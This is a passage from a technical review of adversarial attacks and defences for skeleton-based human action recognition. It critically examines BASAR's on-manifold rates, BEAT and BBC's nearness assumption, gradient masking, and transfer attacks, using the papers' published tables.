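The search starts from a real motion that the classifier already assigns to a different class from x, and gradually brings it closer to x. Diao and colleagues call this a guided manifold walk. The 100% success rate they report follows from the design, because the walk starts with a wrong label and keeps it throughout. The attack is better judged by how close the walk gets to x and whether it ends at a motion that a body could perform.

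The walk repeats three steps:

- **Random exploration** takes a small random step at right angles to the direction of x, so that the search does not get stuck at one place on the decision boundary. The attack makes five such attempts at a time. If fewer than 40% of them still fool the classifier, it shortens the step by 10%, and if more than 60% do, it lengthens it by 10%. The joints of the spine stay where they are, because changes there are conspicuous and do little to fool the classifier.
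- **Aimed probing** moves straight towards the original motion, from x' to x' + β(x − x'). If the classifier now gives the right answer, the attack tries again with a smaller β.
- **Manifold projection** replaces the result with a similar motion that respects the limits of the body. It is slow, so the attack runs it only once every 100 rounds on one data set and every 250 on the others.

The projection starts with inverse kinematics, a standard method in animation that finds joint angles for a skeleton with fixed bones so that its joints come as close as possible to given positions. Working with angles preserves the bone lengths automatically. The attack then adjusts the angles:

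$$\min_{\theta'}\ L(\tilde\theta,\theta') + w\,L(\ddot\theta,\ddot\theta') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_j^{\min}\le\theta'_j\le\theta_j^{\max},\quad C(x')\ne C(x)$$

θ̃ and θ are the angles of the perturbed and original motions, and L is Euclidean distance. The first term keeps the result close to the perturbed motion, and the second matches the result's angular accelerations to those of the original. The limits on each angle rule out poses such as a backward-bending elbow. The attack then converts the angles back into joint positions.

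Sometimes the classifier labels the projected motion correctly, so the attack can't use it. BASAR then returns to the unprojected motion and moves it towards the projected one only for as long as it stays misclassified. But a straight line between two sets of joint positions does not preserve bone lengths. If a forearm's directions at the two ends of the line are 20 degrees apart, the forearm is 1.5% too short halfway along. The final motion can therefore lie off the manifold despite the projection step.

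### The on-manifold rates

Diao and colleagues count an adversarial motion as on-manifold if every frame preserves the bone lengths and stays within the joint limits. They measured the share of adversarial motions that pass this test, called the on-manifold rate, on two data sets. HDM05 contains 2,337 high-quality recordings of 130 actions by five people, and NTU 60 contains more than 56,000 noisier recordings of 60 actions, made with a depth camera.

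The original paper reports attacks on three graph networks, ST-GCN, MS-G3D and SGN. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds two newer ones, CTR-GCN and FR-HEAD. The table gives the on-manifold rates of untargeted attacks, with and without the projection step.

| Classifier | HDM05, with projection | HDM05, without | NTU 60, with projection | NTU 60, without |
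|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.55% | 0.00% | 4.68% | 1.82% |
| MS-G3D | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.86% | 0.57% |
| SGN | 60.52% | 0.00% | 28.95% | 4.55% |
| CTR-GCN | 45.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| FR-HEAD | 93.2% | 5.9% | 10.8% | 7.9% |

The low rates without projection are expected. A skeleton of 25 joints has 24 bones, so fixed bone lengths impose 24 equations on the 75 coordinates in each frame and leave 51 dimensions. A search that doesn't enforce these equations will satisfy them exactly only by chance.

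The set of possible skeletons has 51 of the 75 dimensions, a far larger share than the manifold of photographs has in image space. On average, 68% of the squared length of a random step in a single frame lies along this set, compared with about 0.03% along the manifold for an ImageNet photograph. The component of the step that points off the set still has roughly 57% of the step's length. An attack on motions therefore has many directions that preserve bone lengths, and projection removes a smaller part of a typical perturbation than it would for a photograph.

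Even so, the rates with projection vary widely. For MS-G3D on HDM05, the rate was 0.13%, or about one of the roughly 700 motions attacked. One possible reason is that MS-G3D uses bones explicitly as well as joints. If a perturbation fools it by slightly changing the bones, projection undoes that change, the correct label returns, and the attack has to move away from the manifold again. The average error in bone length fits this explanation. For MS-G3D it was almost the same with projection (1.78%) as without (1.81%), while for ST-GCN projection reduced it from 0.66% to 0.00%.

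Targeted attacks usually ended off the manifold. With projection, the on-manifold rates on HDM05 were 56.98% for ST-GCN, 1.64% for MS-G3D and 20.96% for SGN, and no rate on NTU 60 exceeded 2.63%. Diao and colleagues chose the target class at random, so an attack might have to turn eating into running, which needs a much larger change than turning eating into drinking.

The noise in NTU 60 may also lower the on-manifold rates. Tracking errors can make a bone change length during the original recording, so the attack has to match a different length in each frame. They could also push a joint past its limit before the attack. The on-manifold rate of the unaltered recordings would show how much this matters, but the published tables give rates only for adversarial motions.

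### An image attack applied to motions

BASAR's projection step can also work with other attacks. Diao and colleagues added it to RayS, a black-box attack designed for images, by treating a motion as an image with one number per coordinate. The attack had an L-infinity limit of 0.5 on HDM05 and 0.05 on NTU 60. These are its on-manifold rates:

| Classifier | HDM05, RayS alone | HDM05, with projection | NTU 60, RayS alone | NTU 60, with projection |
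|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 27.2% | 56.7% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| MS-G3D | 0% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| SGN | 60.8% | 94.0% | 95.9% | 99.3% |

The most surprising figure is 95.9% for SGN on NTU 60, because RayS on its own has no rule about bodies. BASAR without projection reached only 4.55% with the same classifier and data.

The other measurements suggest an explanation. RayS moved the joints by 0.19 on average (on the paper's scale) but changed their accelerations by only 0.003, while BASAR without projection moved them by 0.30 and changed their accelerations by 0.10. Shifting the whole skeleton by the same amount in every frame leaves all bone lengths, angles and accelerations the same, and RayS may have found changes close to such a shift. These changes would be on-manifold, since a person can perform the same action standing slightly to one side.

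Results were very different for the Boundary Attack, another image attack, which supplied the first two steps of BASAR's walk but does not use the manifold. Its on-manifold rate was zero in nearly every test and never exceeded 3.60%. Diao and colleagues report that the attack often left the skeleton unrecognisable. The on-manifold rate therefore depends on the attack at least as much as on the classifier and the data, so no single number describes adversarial motions in general.

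### Are on-manifold examples "rather common"?

Both papers describe on-manifold adversarial examples as "rather common" in skeletal motion. BASAR with projection attacked ten combinations of classifier and data set. The on-manifold rate was above half in three of them, all on HDM05, between a quarter and a half in two, and below 11% in five.

The phrase could mean that most adversarial motions lie on the manifold, or that most clean motions have at least one on-manifold adversarial example nearby. The rates don't support the first reading, because BASAR is designed to steer towards the manifold, yet in seven of the ten cases most of its results are still off it. They support the second reading for ST-GCN and FR-HEAD on HDM05, where the attack found a physically possible adversarial motion for more than 90% of recordings. Low rates elsewhere don't refute the second reading, since a search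 can miss examples that exist.

The adversarial motions for SGN are also far from the original motions. With projection, the average change in joint position on HDM05 was 11.53 for SGN, compared with 0.13 for ST-GCN. Diao and colleagues suggest that SGN resists small changes because it also encodes which joint is which. They note that many of the on-manifold adversarial motions for SGN look natural on their own but visibly differ from the original. A high on-manifold rate is less alarming with changes this large than with changes as small as those for ST-GCN.

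The attacks also tended to end in the same few classes. On HDM05, untargeted attacks on ST-GCN often produced the label for jumping jacks or a kick with the left leg, whatever the starting motion. On NTU 60, attacks on ST-GCN and MS-G3D often produced "use a fan". Diao and colleagues speculate that these classes share a boundary with many others. If so, much of the evidence concerns only a few parts of each classifier's decision boundary.

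### Possible motions and probable motions

In these papers, "on-manifold" means that a body could take every pose in the motion. BASAR's test uses no probabilities or labels, whereas Stutz and colleagues set the much stricter requirement that the original label remain the most probable one under the distribution of real data.

Many motions that nobody would ever perform can pass the on-manifold test. For example, if a recording of someone walking has constant bone lengths and every joint within its limits, its frames can be shuffled and each one will still pass. The whole motion then counts as on-manifold, although the person jumps from pose to pose thirty times a second. BASAR would not produce this motion, because its projection step matches accelerations to the original, but the on-manifold rate does not measure whether that step succeeded. The test also does not cover balance or contact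 with the floor.

The set of possible skeletons is therefore much larger than the data manifold. It has 51 dimensions per frame, and the frames can vary independently, so a 100-frame motion has 5,100 dimensions. Real movements are smooth and repetitive, so they surely have far fewer. BASAR's test rejects only impossible motions, so a motion that passes may still be far from any movement in the data.

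A physically possible adversarial motion may really show a different action from the original. BASAR starts from a real recording of another action, which lies on the manifold and which the classifier may well have labelled correctly. If its walk toward the original motion stops too early, the result may still be that other action. Checking bone lengths can't detect this, so Diao and colleagues asked people which action the motions showed.

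The test is also impossible on some data. Kinetics-400 contains more than 260,000 skeletons that software extracted from YouTube videos, and joints are often missing. BASAR cannot calculate joint angles without them, so it used joint positions instead, and Diao and colleagues could not report an on-manifold rate. The same applies to UAV-Human, filmed from a drone, and Skeletics-152, also taken from online video. Bone-length error is the best available evidence for video from outside the laboratory. On Kinetics-400 with ST-GCN, for example, it averaged 2.54% with projection and 3.53% without.

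### What viewers noticed

Fifty people took part in the study, and all of them viewed untargeted attacks on HDM05. Diao and colleagues left out the noisier data sets because viewers found it hard to tell whether a motion in them had been attacked.

In the first test, viewers watched an adversarial motion for six seconds and chose between its true label and the label the classifier had given it. They chose the true label 79.64% of the time on average (88.13% for ST-GCN, 83.33% for MS-G3D and 67.47% for SGN), while guessing would give 50%. If viewers guessed whenever they were unsure, they recognised the original action in only about 35% of the SGN trials. Some actions may be hard to recognise from a moving skeleton, but the result leaves real doubt about whether many of the SGN examples kept their true label, and any that didn't are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

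The second test compared motions made with and without projection. Viewers judged the projected one more natural in 85% of cases. Projection both enforces the limits of the body and matches the accelerations, so this test can't show which of the two made the difference. SMART's comparison suggests acceleration matters a great deal.

In the third and strictest test, viewers saw the original motion on the left and either an identical copy or an adversarial version on the right, and had to decide whether the two looked the same. Diao and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who recognised fewer than 80% of the identical pairs. On average, viewers judged 89.90% of the adversarial motions to be the same as the originals, including 94.63% of the on-manifold examples and 84.69% of the off-manifold ones.

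"On-manifold" seems to have a looser meaning in this comparison. Diao and colleagues report that half of the pairs in the third test came from attacks on ST-GCN and half from attacks on MS-G3D. Hardly any MS-G3D examples passed the test of bones and joints, even with projection. The 94.63% is therefore most likely the result for motions made with the projection step, about half of which would fail the paper's definition of "on-manifold". SGN, which required the largest changes, was not part of the third test.

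The ten-percentage-point gap still shows that the projection step makes an attack harder to notice. Even without that step, most motions looked identical to the original. The ones that fooled viewers had only very small deviations, so a motion can be slightly impossible without anyone noticing.

Diao and colleagues also argue that on-manifold examples are more dangerous because a person could act them out in front of a camera. A person could in principle perform any motion that respects the body's limits and dynamics, but they would have to reproduce small deviations in every frame, and the tracking errors of an ordinary depth camera could easily be larger than those deviations. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* reports a step toward a physical attack, in which computer-generated videos of perturbed skeletons still caused errors. The extended BASAR paper leaves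 attacking a real system to future work.

### What BASAR contributes to the nearness assumption

BASAR has no perturbation budget, but it makes the distance to the clean motion as small as it can. With ST-GCN on HDM05, its search ended very close to the original, with or without projection. An adversarial motion is no farther from the manifold than from a clean motion on it, so these results were also close to the manifold.

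When the walk stays far from the original, the inequality guarantees very little. Without projection, the adversarial motions for SGN on HDM05 had an average bone-length error of 39.64%, or about 10 cm for a 25 cm forearm. With the Boundary Attack on NTU 60, the average error in untargeted attacks was above 100% for all three classifiers. These motions fool the classifier, but their skeletons are far from any possible body. They contradict the assumption that adversarial examples lie near the data manifold, unless they are excluded from the definition because an unrecognisable skeleton has no true label.

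The tables in the BASAR papers support a more limited claim than the BEAT paper makes. For some classifiers, almost every recording in a clean data set has adversarial examples on or very near the set of possible motions. The tables do not show that all adversarial motions lie there, and they do not estimate how probable any of them would be as real data, which is what BEAT's energy model describes.

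### Attacks that follow the motion manifold

BASAR typically sends the classifier thousands of queries for each motion, which a real system might notice. In *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, Lu, Wang and colleagues describe an attack that needs no queries. Their attacker has only unlabelled motions and no access to the classifier or its training data. They cite BASAR for the view that adversarial examples are likely to lie "in or near the motion manifold" and conclude that an attack should search along it.

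Their method first trains an encoder that places similar motions close together in a latent space. It divides the motions into 120 clusters and ignores the ten whose centres are nearest to the motion under attack. The attack then pushes the motion away from its original position in the latent space and towards the remaining centres, which probably belong to other actions.

An ordinary gradient treats each frame as independent, and Lu and colleagues argue that this tends to drag a motion off the manifold. They replace it with a gradient that takes account of how one frame leads to the next. If S_t is the frame at time t and J is the attack's loss, the simpler version is

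$$\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{t-1}}\right)_{\text{new}} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{t-1}} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial S_t}\,A_t$$

where A_t describes how frame t responds to a change in frame t − 1. The attack estimates it from the motion itself.

Suppose A_t is 1 and the ordinary gradient for one coordinate of the wrist is +2 in the second-to-last frame and −3 in the last. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it would push the wrist in opposite directions in the two frames and make it jitter. The new gradient for the earlier frame is 2 − 3 = −1, so the attack pushes the wrist the same way in both. A second version also includes the gradient from two frames ahead to account for acceleration.

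On NTU 60 with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, this second version changed the predicted label for 9.96% to 35.23% of motions, depending on the classifier. With the ordinary gradient, the range was 9.55% to 34.09%. The success rate rose only slightly, but a combined measure of the changes in position, bone length and acceleration fell by almost a third, from 95.87 to 65.60. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to adversarial motions that stay closer to the manifold. However, their measure compares each motion with its original, so it doesn't show whether a body could perform the altered motion.

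Newer attacks continue to build the structure of the body into the search. *Bones of Contention* (2025) describes a black-box attack that corrects bone lengths and consistency over time while searching for the decision boundary. If the perturbation changes direction abruptly between two frames, the attack turns it back towards its direction in the earlier frame. It also uses fewer queries by perturbing only the most important joints.

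*Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) draws on the distribution of real motions instead of comparing each adversarial motion only with its own original. It measures how much bone lengths vary between frames and how often the feet slide. BASAR's on-manifold rate cannot detect foot sliding, because a planted foot can drift across the floor while every frame remains a possible pose. The attack did better on both measures than the methods it was compared with, and its motions stayed closer to the distribution of real movement dynamics. Closeness to that distribution is closer than the on-manifold rate to what Stutz and colleagues mean by the data manifold, but it does not establish that the original label is the most probable one.

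## Defences built on the nearness assumption

If every adversarial motion lies close to real movement, a developer can prepare a classifier for new kinds of attack by training it to give the same label to everything close to each real motion. BEAT attempts this for skeletal motion, and its successor, BBC (Bayesian Boundary Correction), extends the method to photographs. Both depend on how they define "close" and on the assumption that close inputs are probable.

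### How BEAT changes a trained classifier

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Let g(x)[y] be the logit of class y for a motion x. Wang and colleagues use the same logits to define how probable the motion itself is:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z} = \frac{\sum_y e^{g(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

E is the energy, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Low energy means high density, and a motion has low energy whenever at least one class has a large logit.

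BEAT extends this model to a clean motion x, an adversarial version x' and the correct label y:

$$p(x, x', y) = \frac{\exp\{g(x)[y] + g(x')[y] - \lambda\, d(x,x')\}}{Z}$$

A clean motion x, an adversarial version x' and their correct class y are a probable combination if y has a large logit for both motions and the distance d(x, x') between them is small. The weight λ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. For a given clean motion and its class, the density of adversarial versions is proportional to exp{g(x')[y] − λd(x, x')}, where g(x')[y] is the logit of y for x'.

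During training, BEAT draws samples from this distribution and raises the correct class's logit for them. Wang and Diao (2023), in *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction*, give the sampling step for BBC:

$$x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\nabla_{x'}\big(g(x'_t)[y] - \lambda\, d(x,x'_t)\big) + s\,\xi_t$$

where s is the step size and ξ is random noise. The gradient moves the sample towards a *higher* logit for the correct class, while PGD moves it towards a higher loss. As written, then, the rule tends to produce noisy neighbours that the classifier gets right, not the errors an attacker would look for.

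The original classifier stays frozen. BEAT adds small networks f₁ to f₅, which take the classifier's logits as input and compute a correction:

$$\text{logits}_i(x) = g(x) + f_i(g(x))$$

BEAT samples the five networks from the many that fit the training data and averages their predictions. Each network has two layers as wide as the number of classes. For the 60 classes of NTU 60, that is about 7,300 weights, while the classifiers have millions. Wang and colleagues call this a black-box defence because the developer doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know its design, although sampling needs gradients through the classifier.

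This design limits which errors BEAT can correct. Suppose an attacker alters a recording of someone running until its 60 logits match those of a real kick. The added networks receive the same numbers for both motions, so they can't correct the run without misclassifying the kick. They can help only if adversarial motions produce logits that real motions of other classes don't.

### Distance to the clean motion

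The distance d is where knowledge of the human body enters:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{MB}\sum\|BL(x)-BL(x')\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\sum_{m,j}\|q^{(k)}_{m,j}(x)-q^{(k)}_{m,j}(x')\|_2^2$$

M is the number of frames, B the number of bones and J the number of joints. BL lists the bone lengths in each frame, and q⁽ᵏ⁾ is a joint's position, velocity or acceleration for k = 0, 1 or 2. Both terms of d compare x' with the clean motion x, so d measures the distance to a single point on the motion manifold. Wang and colleagues, however, say that d describes the distribution of adversarial examples near the manifold.

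Suppose a person performs the same action 10 cm further to the left. Every joint moves by 0.1 m, but bone lengths, velocities and accelerations stay the same, so d is 0.1² = 0.01. Now suppose an attacker stretches the neck by raising the head 2 cm in every frame. Only one of 25 joints and one of 24 bones change, so d is 0.02²/25 + 0.02²/24, or about 0.00003. By this measure, the stretched neck is about 300 times closer to the original than the natural sideways shift is.

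One attack in *Bones of Contention* replaces the lower body with a sitting, crouching or kneeling posture and leaves the arms and head unchanged. Someone can take a selfie sitting down, for example, so the label stays the same and the new motion may well lie near the manifold. But the new motion is far from the original recording, so BEAT's model assigns it a low probability.

### From close to probable

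Wang and colleagues write that adversarial examples are close to the clean data and "hence should also have relatively low energy". Closeness alone does not guarantee low energy, because a short step in a direction where the data hardly vary can greatly lower the density and so raise the energy.

Wang and Diao limit the claim to vulnerable classifiers, which makes it easier to defend. If a clean motion has logits of 10 for running and 2 for kicking, and an attack swaps them, the sum of exponentials doesn't change, so both motions have the same energy. But the attacked motion's energy comes from the classifier's mistaken confidence in "kicking" and is not evidence of how often such a motion occurs in real data.

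The nearness assumption may not need to be true of real data if we treat it only as a training target. On this reading, BEAT trains the classifier to label the surroundings of each clean motion correctly, much as adversarial training does. Wang and Diao note that their model reduces to basic adversarial training if d is Euclidean and the perturbation must stay within a fixed budget. The defence would then depend on whether the samples cover the places where attackers can find errors.

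### What the citations support

In their closing discussion, Wang and colleagues assume that "all adversarial samples are distributed closely to the data manifold". They say this is true for images, citing Stutz and colleagues, and for skeletal motion, citing BASAR, "but not necessarily for other data".

Neither source shows that adversarial examples lie near the data manifold. The regular adversarial examples of Stutz and colleagues were about as far from the manifold as their perturbations allowed. BASAR showed that on-manifold examples can be made, but some of the skeletons in its tables were far from any possible body. Both papers examined only the examples that particular attacks found, so neither could establish a claim about all adversarial examples.

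Wang and Diao repeat the sentence in the BBC paper, but elsewhere they describe adversarial examples as "near the data manifold, both on-manifold and off-manifold". This suggests a more charitable reading, in which the citations show that both kinds exist, and the examples are near the manifold because the perturbations are small. That reasoning is correct for attacks limited to small perturbations, but not for attacks without that limit.

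### BEAT's results on skeletal motion

Wang and colleagues tested four classifiers against two attacks, SMART and CIASA. They ran SMART for 1,000 steps, but ran CIASA for only 100 on the larger data sets because 1,000 would have taken about two months. They compared BEAT with several other defences, including TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for a clean input and a perturbed one. The table shows accuracy on clean NTU 60 motions and the success rate of each attack.

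| Classifier | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, BEAT | SMART vs TRADES | SMART vs BEAT | CIASA vs TRADES | CIASA vs BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 76.81% | 76.45% | 100% | 62.99% | 73.75% | 71.28% |
| CTR-GCN | 82.90% | 82.77% | 100% | 73.16% | 76.90% | 62.85% |
| SGN | 86.22% | 86.07% | 100% | 40.10% | 76.56% | 34.31% |
| MS-G3D | 89.36% | 88.78% | 99.96% | 32.31% | 48.52% | 34.21% |

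Without a defence, the SMART attack succeeded on 100% of the motions that SGN had classified correctly. BEAT reduced the success rate to 40.10% with almost no loss of accuracy, so SGN still classified 51.6% of all test motions correctly under attack. BEAT gave much weaker protection on NTU 120, a larger version of the data set with 120 actions, where SMART still succeeded against CTR-GCN 85.66% of the time.

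The comparison somewhat favours BEAT. Wang and colleagues trained TRADES against attacks of only 20 steps, with a budget of 0.005, and then tested it against attacks of 1,000 steps. They chose 20 steps to keep training times comparable. When they raised the budget in stages to 0.05, TRADES became more robust but less accurate, and it still performed worse than BEAT.

Wang and colleagues also attached the small networks to a classifier and trained them with TRADES, to separate the effect of modelling adversarial examples from that of averaging several networks. The table shows SMART's success rate against SGN on NTU 60.

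| Added networks | BEAT | TRADES with added networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.39% | 97.40% |
| 3 | 57.13% | 80.37% |
| 5 | 40.10% | 59.03% |
| 7 | 27.40% | 48.97% |

With one added network, BEAT's model of adversarial examples gave almost no protection. With five added networks, averaging with TRADES training reduced the attack's success by 38 percentage points, and BEAT's training reduced it by another 19, so averaging accounts for most of the gain. The remaining 19 points do not isolate the effect of the motion distance d, because BEAT's training differs from TRADES in several ways. Replacing d with the ordinary Euclidean distance and keeping the rest of BEAT unchanged would be a more direct test.

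### BBC on photographs

A photograph has no bones or joints, so BBC needs a different distance. Wang and Diao use LPIPS, which compares the internal features that a neural network computes for two images:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l w_l\left\|\frac{\hat h_l(x)}{\sqrt{W_l H_l}} - \frac{\hat h_l(x')}{\sqrt{W_l H_l}}\right\|_2^2$$

where ĥ_l contains the normalised features in layer l, W_l and H_l are that layer's width and height, and w_l is a weight. The features come from AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet. Wang and Diao argue that people can't see adversarial changes, so adversarial images must lie close to the manifold, and a good measure of perceived similarity should describe it well. However, LPIPS again measures the distance to the clean image. Changes too small for people to see can also move the features of an ordinary network a long way, which is one reason adversarial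 examples exist.

In the first results on CIFAR-10, BBC reached 94.7% accuracy on clean images and 93.7% under 50 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in the same comparison reached 59.8%, and a very large network trained with 500,000 extra images reached 67.2% under a similar attack. BBC seemed to have removed nearly all the damage without changing the classifier's weights.

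By contrast, Wang and Diao report that the original BBC had difficulty defending against AutoAttack, so they added random noise to each input before classifying it. With a standard deviation of 0.02, accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.5% at a budget of 4/255 and 6.3% at 8/255. With a standard deviation of 0.03, those figures rose to 39.8% and 13.3%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 85.2%.

They also used the noise to detect attacks, flagging an image if adding noise changed its predicted class. At 8/255 and the lower noise level, this caught 63.2% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 11.0% of clean ones. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for images that keep their wrong label when noise is added.

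Every adversarial image within 8/255 of a clean photograph satisfies the inequality for closeness to the manifold. The nearness assumption therefore held for all the images AutoAttack produced, but BBC still misclassified most of them.

### Empty regions or vanishing gradients

Wang and Diao attribute the failure to gaps in BBC's sampling. The samples collect at a certain distance from the manifold, leaving an empty region closer to it where AutoAttack can find errors. Such gaps are plausible because samples of random noise in many dimensions form a thin shell with almost nothing inside. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a total length of about 0.55, and a sample shorter than 0.52 is extremely rare.

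They take the benefit of adding noise as support for this explanation, since noise pushes an adversarial image outwards to where the training samples were. But noise can also disrupt a finely tuned perturbation even without such gaps, so the improvement isn't evidence for their explanation in particular. The shell is also mostly empty, because no practical number of samples can cover all the directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

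The other possibility is that PGD failed because BBC had obfuscated gradients. Wang and Diao reject this and give several pieces of evidence:

- An attack with 20 steps left accuracy at 79.1%, while a single-step attack left it at 90.5%. If the gradients were useless, taking more steps should not help.
- Larger budgets did more damage. In one test, accuracy fell from 93.3% without an attack to 48.4% at a budget of 0.07.
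- For motions, they built EoT-SMART, which averages the gradient over several randomly altered inputs at each step. It changed the results by at most 3.5 percentage points.

These checks are useful, but they don't rule out very weak gradients. EoT-SMART averages many gradients because it is designed for defences whose randomness makes each one unreliable. BEAT's five networks stay fixed after training, and averaging tiny gradients still gives a tiny gradient.

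Wang and Diao state that BBC's gradients do not vanish by definition. Yet their measurements show the average gradient approaching zero as more networks are added, and they credit BBC's robustness to this effect. They cite a theoretical result that the average gradient of an infinitely wide Bayesian network reaches zero with unlimited data. But a point where the gradient is zero can still have adversarial examples close to it. If the classifier's margin in some direction u is 1 − 100u², the gradient at u = 0 is zero, but a step of just over 0.1 flips the label.

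Another experiment helps distinguish the two explanations. Wang and Diao suspected that ordinary training might produce features too vulnerable for BBC to repair, so they started from JEM, a network trained as an energy model from the beginning. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| Attack | JEM | JEM with BBC |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 6.6% | 85.4% |
| APGD-DLR | 12.5% | 22.7% |
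| FAB | 10.9% | 74.4% |
| Square | 18.7% | 44.8% |
| All four | 5.5% | 15.5% |

APGD-CE and APGD-DLR search in the same way but use different loss functions. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks exponentially as the correct class's lead in the logits grows. A lead of 30 scales the gradient by e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors can easily distort a gradient that small. APGD-DLR uses a ratio of differences between logits, so making all the logits larger doesn't weaken it. Changing the loss alone lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 22.7%. Square, which uses no gradients, also lowered accuracy far more than APGD-CE did.

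BBC raised accuracy under all four attacks together from 5.5% to 15.5%, so it seems to have made the network somewhat more robust. But weak gradients would explain why two gradient attacks with the same budget gave such different results, while gaps in the sampling would not. They probably also account for much of the apparent robustness to PGD.

BASAR's results hint at the same for motions, because the attack uses only predicted classes. BEAT cut SMART's success against SGN on NTU 60 by more than half, but the average distance BASAR had to move the joints rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues describe such increases as making attacks more visible. The small increase also suggests that some adversarial motions were still almost as close to the originals as before.

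### Attacks built on another classifier

Wang and colleagues did not test BEAT with transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples built on the attacker's own network. They considered such attacks unreliable for skeletal motion because success depended heavily on the attacker's choice of network. *TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made transfer attacks on skeletal motion more effective and included BEAT in its benchmark.

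The TASAR attack uses BEAT's method. It appends small Bayesian networks to the attacker's classifier and trains them to work even when random noise changes their weights. This smooths the loss, and adversarial examples found on a smooth loss tend to transfer better. TASAR also accounts for how each frame of a motion influences the next. Against undefended classifiers, its average success rate was 35.5%, 23.4 percentage points higher than SMART's.

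The table shows TASAR's success rates on NTU 60 with an L-infinity budget of 0.01.

| Attacker's network | Target | No defence | BEAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | ST-GCN | 99.29% | 97.98% | 12.50% |
| ST-GCN | MS-G3D | 64.60% | 52.34% | 10.22% |
| ST-GCN | CTR-GCN | 20.33% | 19.53% | 12.50% |
| MS-G3D | ST-GCN | 48.87% | 40.63% | 19.79% |
| MS-G3D | MS-G3D | 99.61% | 100.00% | 14.58% |
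| MS-G3D | CTR-GCN | 41.49% | 32.29% | 17.71% |

BEAT gave little protection, and almost none when the attacker used the same kind of network as the defender. TRADES, which had failed completely against SMART in most of BEAT's white-box tests on NTU 60, did much better here, probably because it retrains the whole classifier, while BEAT leaves it unchanged. A motion that strongly fools the frozen classifier gives BEAT's added networks misleading logits.

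Attacks with SMART reveal the same weakness in BEAT. When Wang and colleagues attacked MS-G3D through BEAT's added networks, SMART succeeded 32.31% of the time on NTU 60. When Diao and colleagues built the examples on an MS-G3D network without BEAT, SMART succeeded against the protected version 79.68% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the settings differ. But a white-box attacker can also ignore the added networks and attack the frozen classifier directly, so BEAT's white-box results probably overstate its robustness.

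*QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Wang and Diao, also reports that BEAT and TRADES brought only limited improvements for classifiers trained mostly on unlabelled motions. Its new defence, which doesn't depend on the motion manifold, rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and replaces some of the network's internal features with the closest entries in a fixed-size list.

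Rounding absorbs many small changes but enlarges others. If an attacker can move each coordinate by 0.01 in a chosen direction, about 90% of the coordinates still round to the same value, but the other 10% cross a rounding threshold and change by 0.1. Chen and colleagues also present the interrupted gradient as an advantage, although an attacker can approximate it just as developers do in training. They report better robustness against attacks that use no gradients as well, which is more informative.

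### Training on both kinds of example

The researchers who developed BASAR also proposed a defence that treats on-manifold and off-manifold examples separately. Mixed-manifold adversarial training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_c L_c + \mu_{on} L_{on} + \mu_{off} L_{off}\right], \qquad \mu_c+\mu_{on}+\mu_{off}=1$$

The method has losses for clean motions, on-manifold adversarial motions and off-manifold adversarial motions. One version generates the adversarial motions with BASAR, using the projection step for the on-manifold ones and omitting it for the off-manifold ones. The other version uses SMART in the same way, with and without the loss that keeps a motion looking natural. In the SMART version, "on-manifold" is only approximate, because that loss penalises changes in bone length but doesn't prevent them.

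The idea is that on-manifold examples resemble new training data and should improve accuracy, while off-manifold examples should mainly improve robustness. The table shows a test of this for the SMART version on HDM05. Each cell gives accuracy on clean motions, followed by robustness under 200 steps of SMART.

| Training | ST-GCN | MS-G3D | SGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% / 0.58% | 94.4% / 1.47% | 94.1% / 22.56% |
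| Clean and on-manifold | 90.6% / 64.31% | 95.1% / 79.75% | 94.0% / 29.36% |
| Clean and off-manifold | 85.3% / 62.83% | 94.2% / 83.86% | 93.4% / 39.17% |
| Mixed, best weights | 91.0% / 62.33% | 93.8% / 84.79% | 93.9% / 48.44% |
| TRADES | 85.8% / 65.83% | 90.0% / 84.33% | 91.2% / 36.53% |

On-manifold examples gave better accuracy than off-manifold ones for all three classifiers, which agrees with Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold robustness is a form of generalization. Contrary to expectation, on-manifold examples alone also gave slightly more robustness than off-manifold ones with ST-GCN. A mixture of the two was clearly the most robust choice only for SGN. On the other two classifiers, its main advantage over TRADES was higher accuracy.

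The researchers chose HDM05 because noise in larger data sets would have made the effect of on-manifold examples hard to judge. But HDM05 is small, so the improvement in accuracy may partly reflect a shortage of training data. Some published figures for the BASAR version are also puzzling. ST-GCN's robustness apparently rises from 47.54% under 50 steps of SMART to 92.63% under 200, although a longer attack should do at least as much damage.

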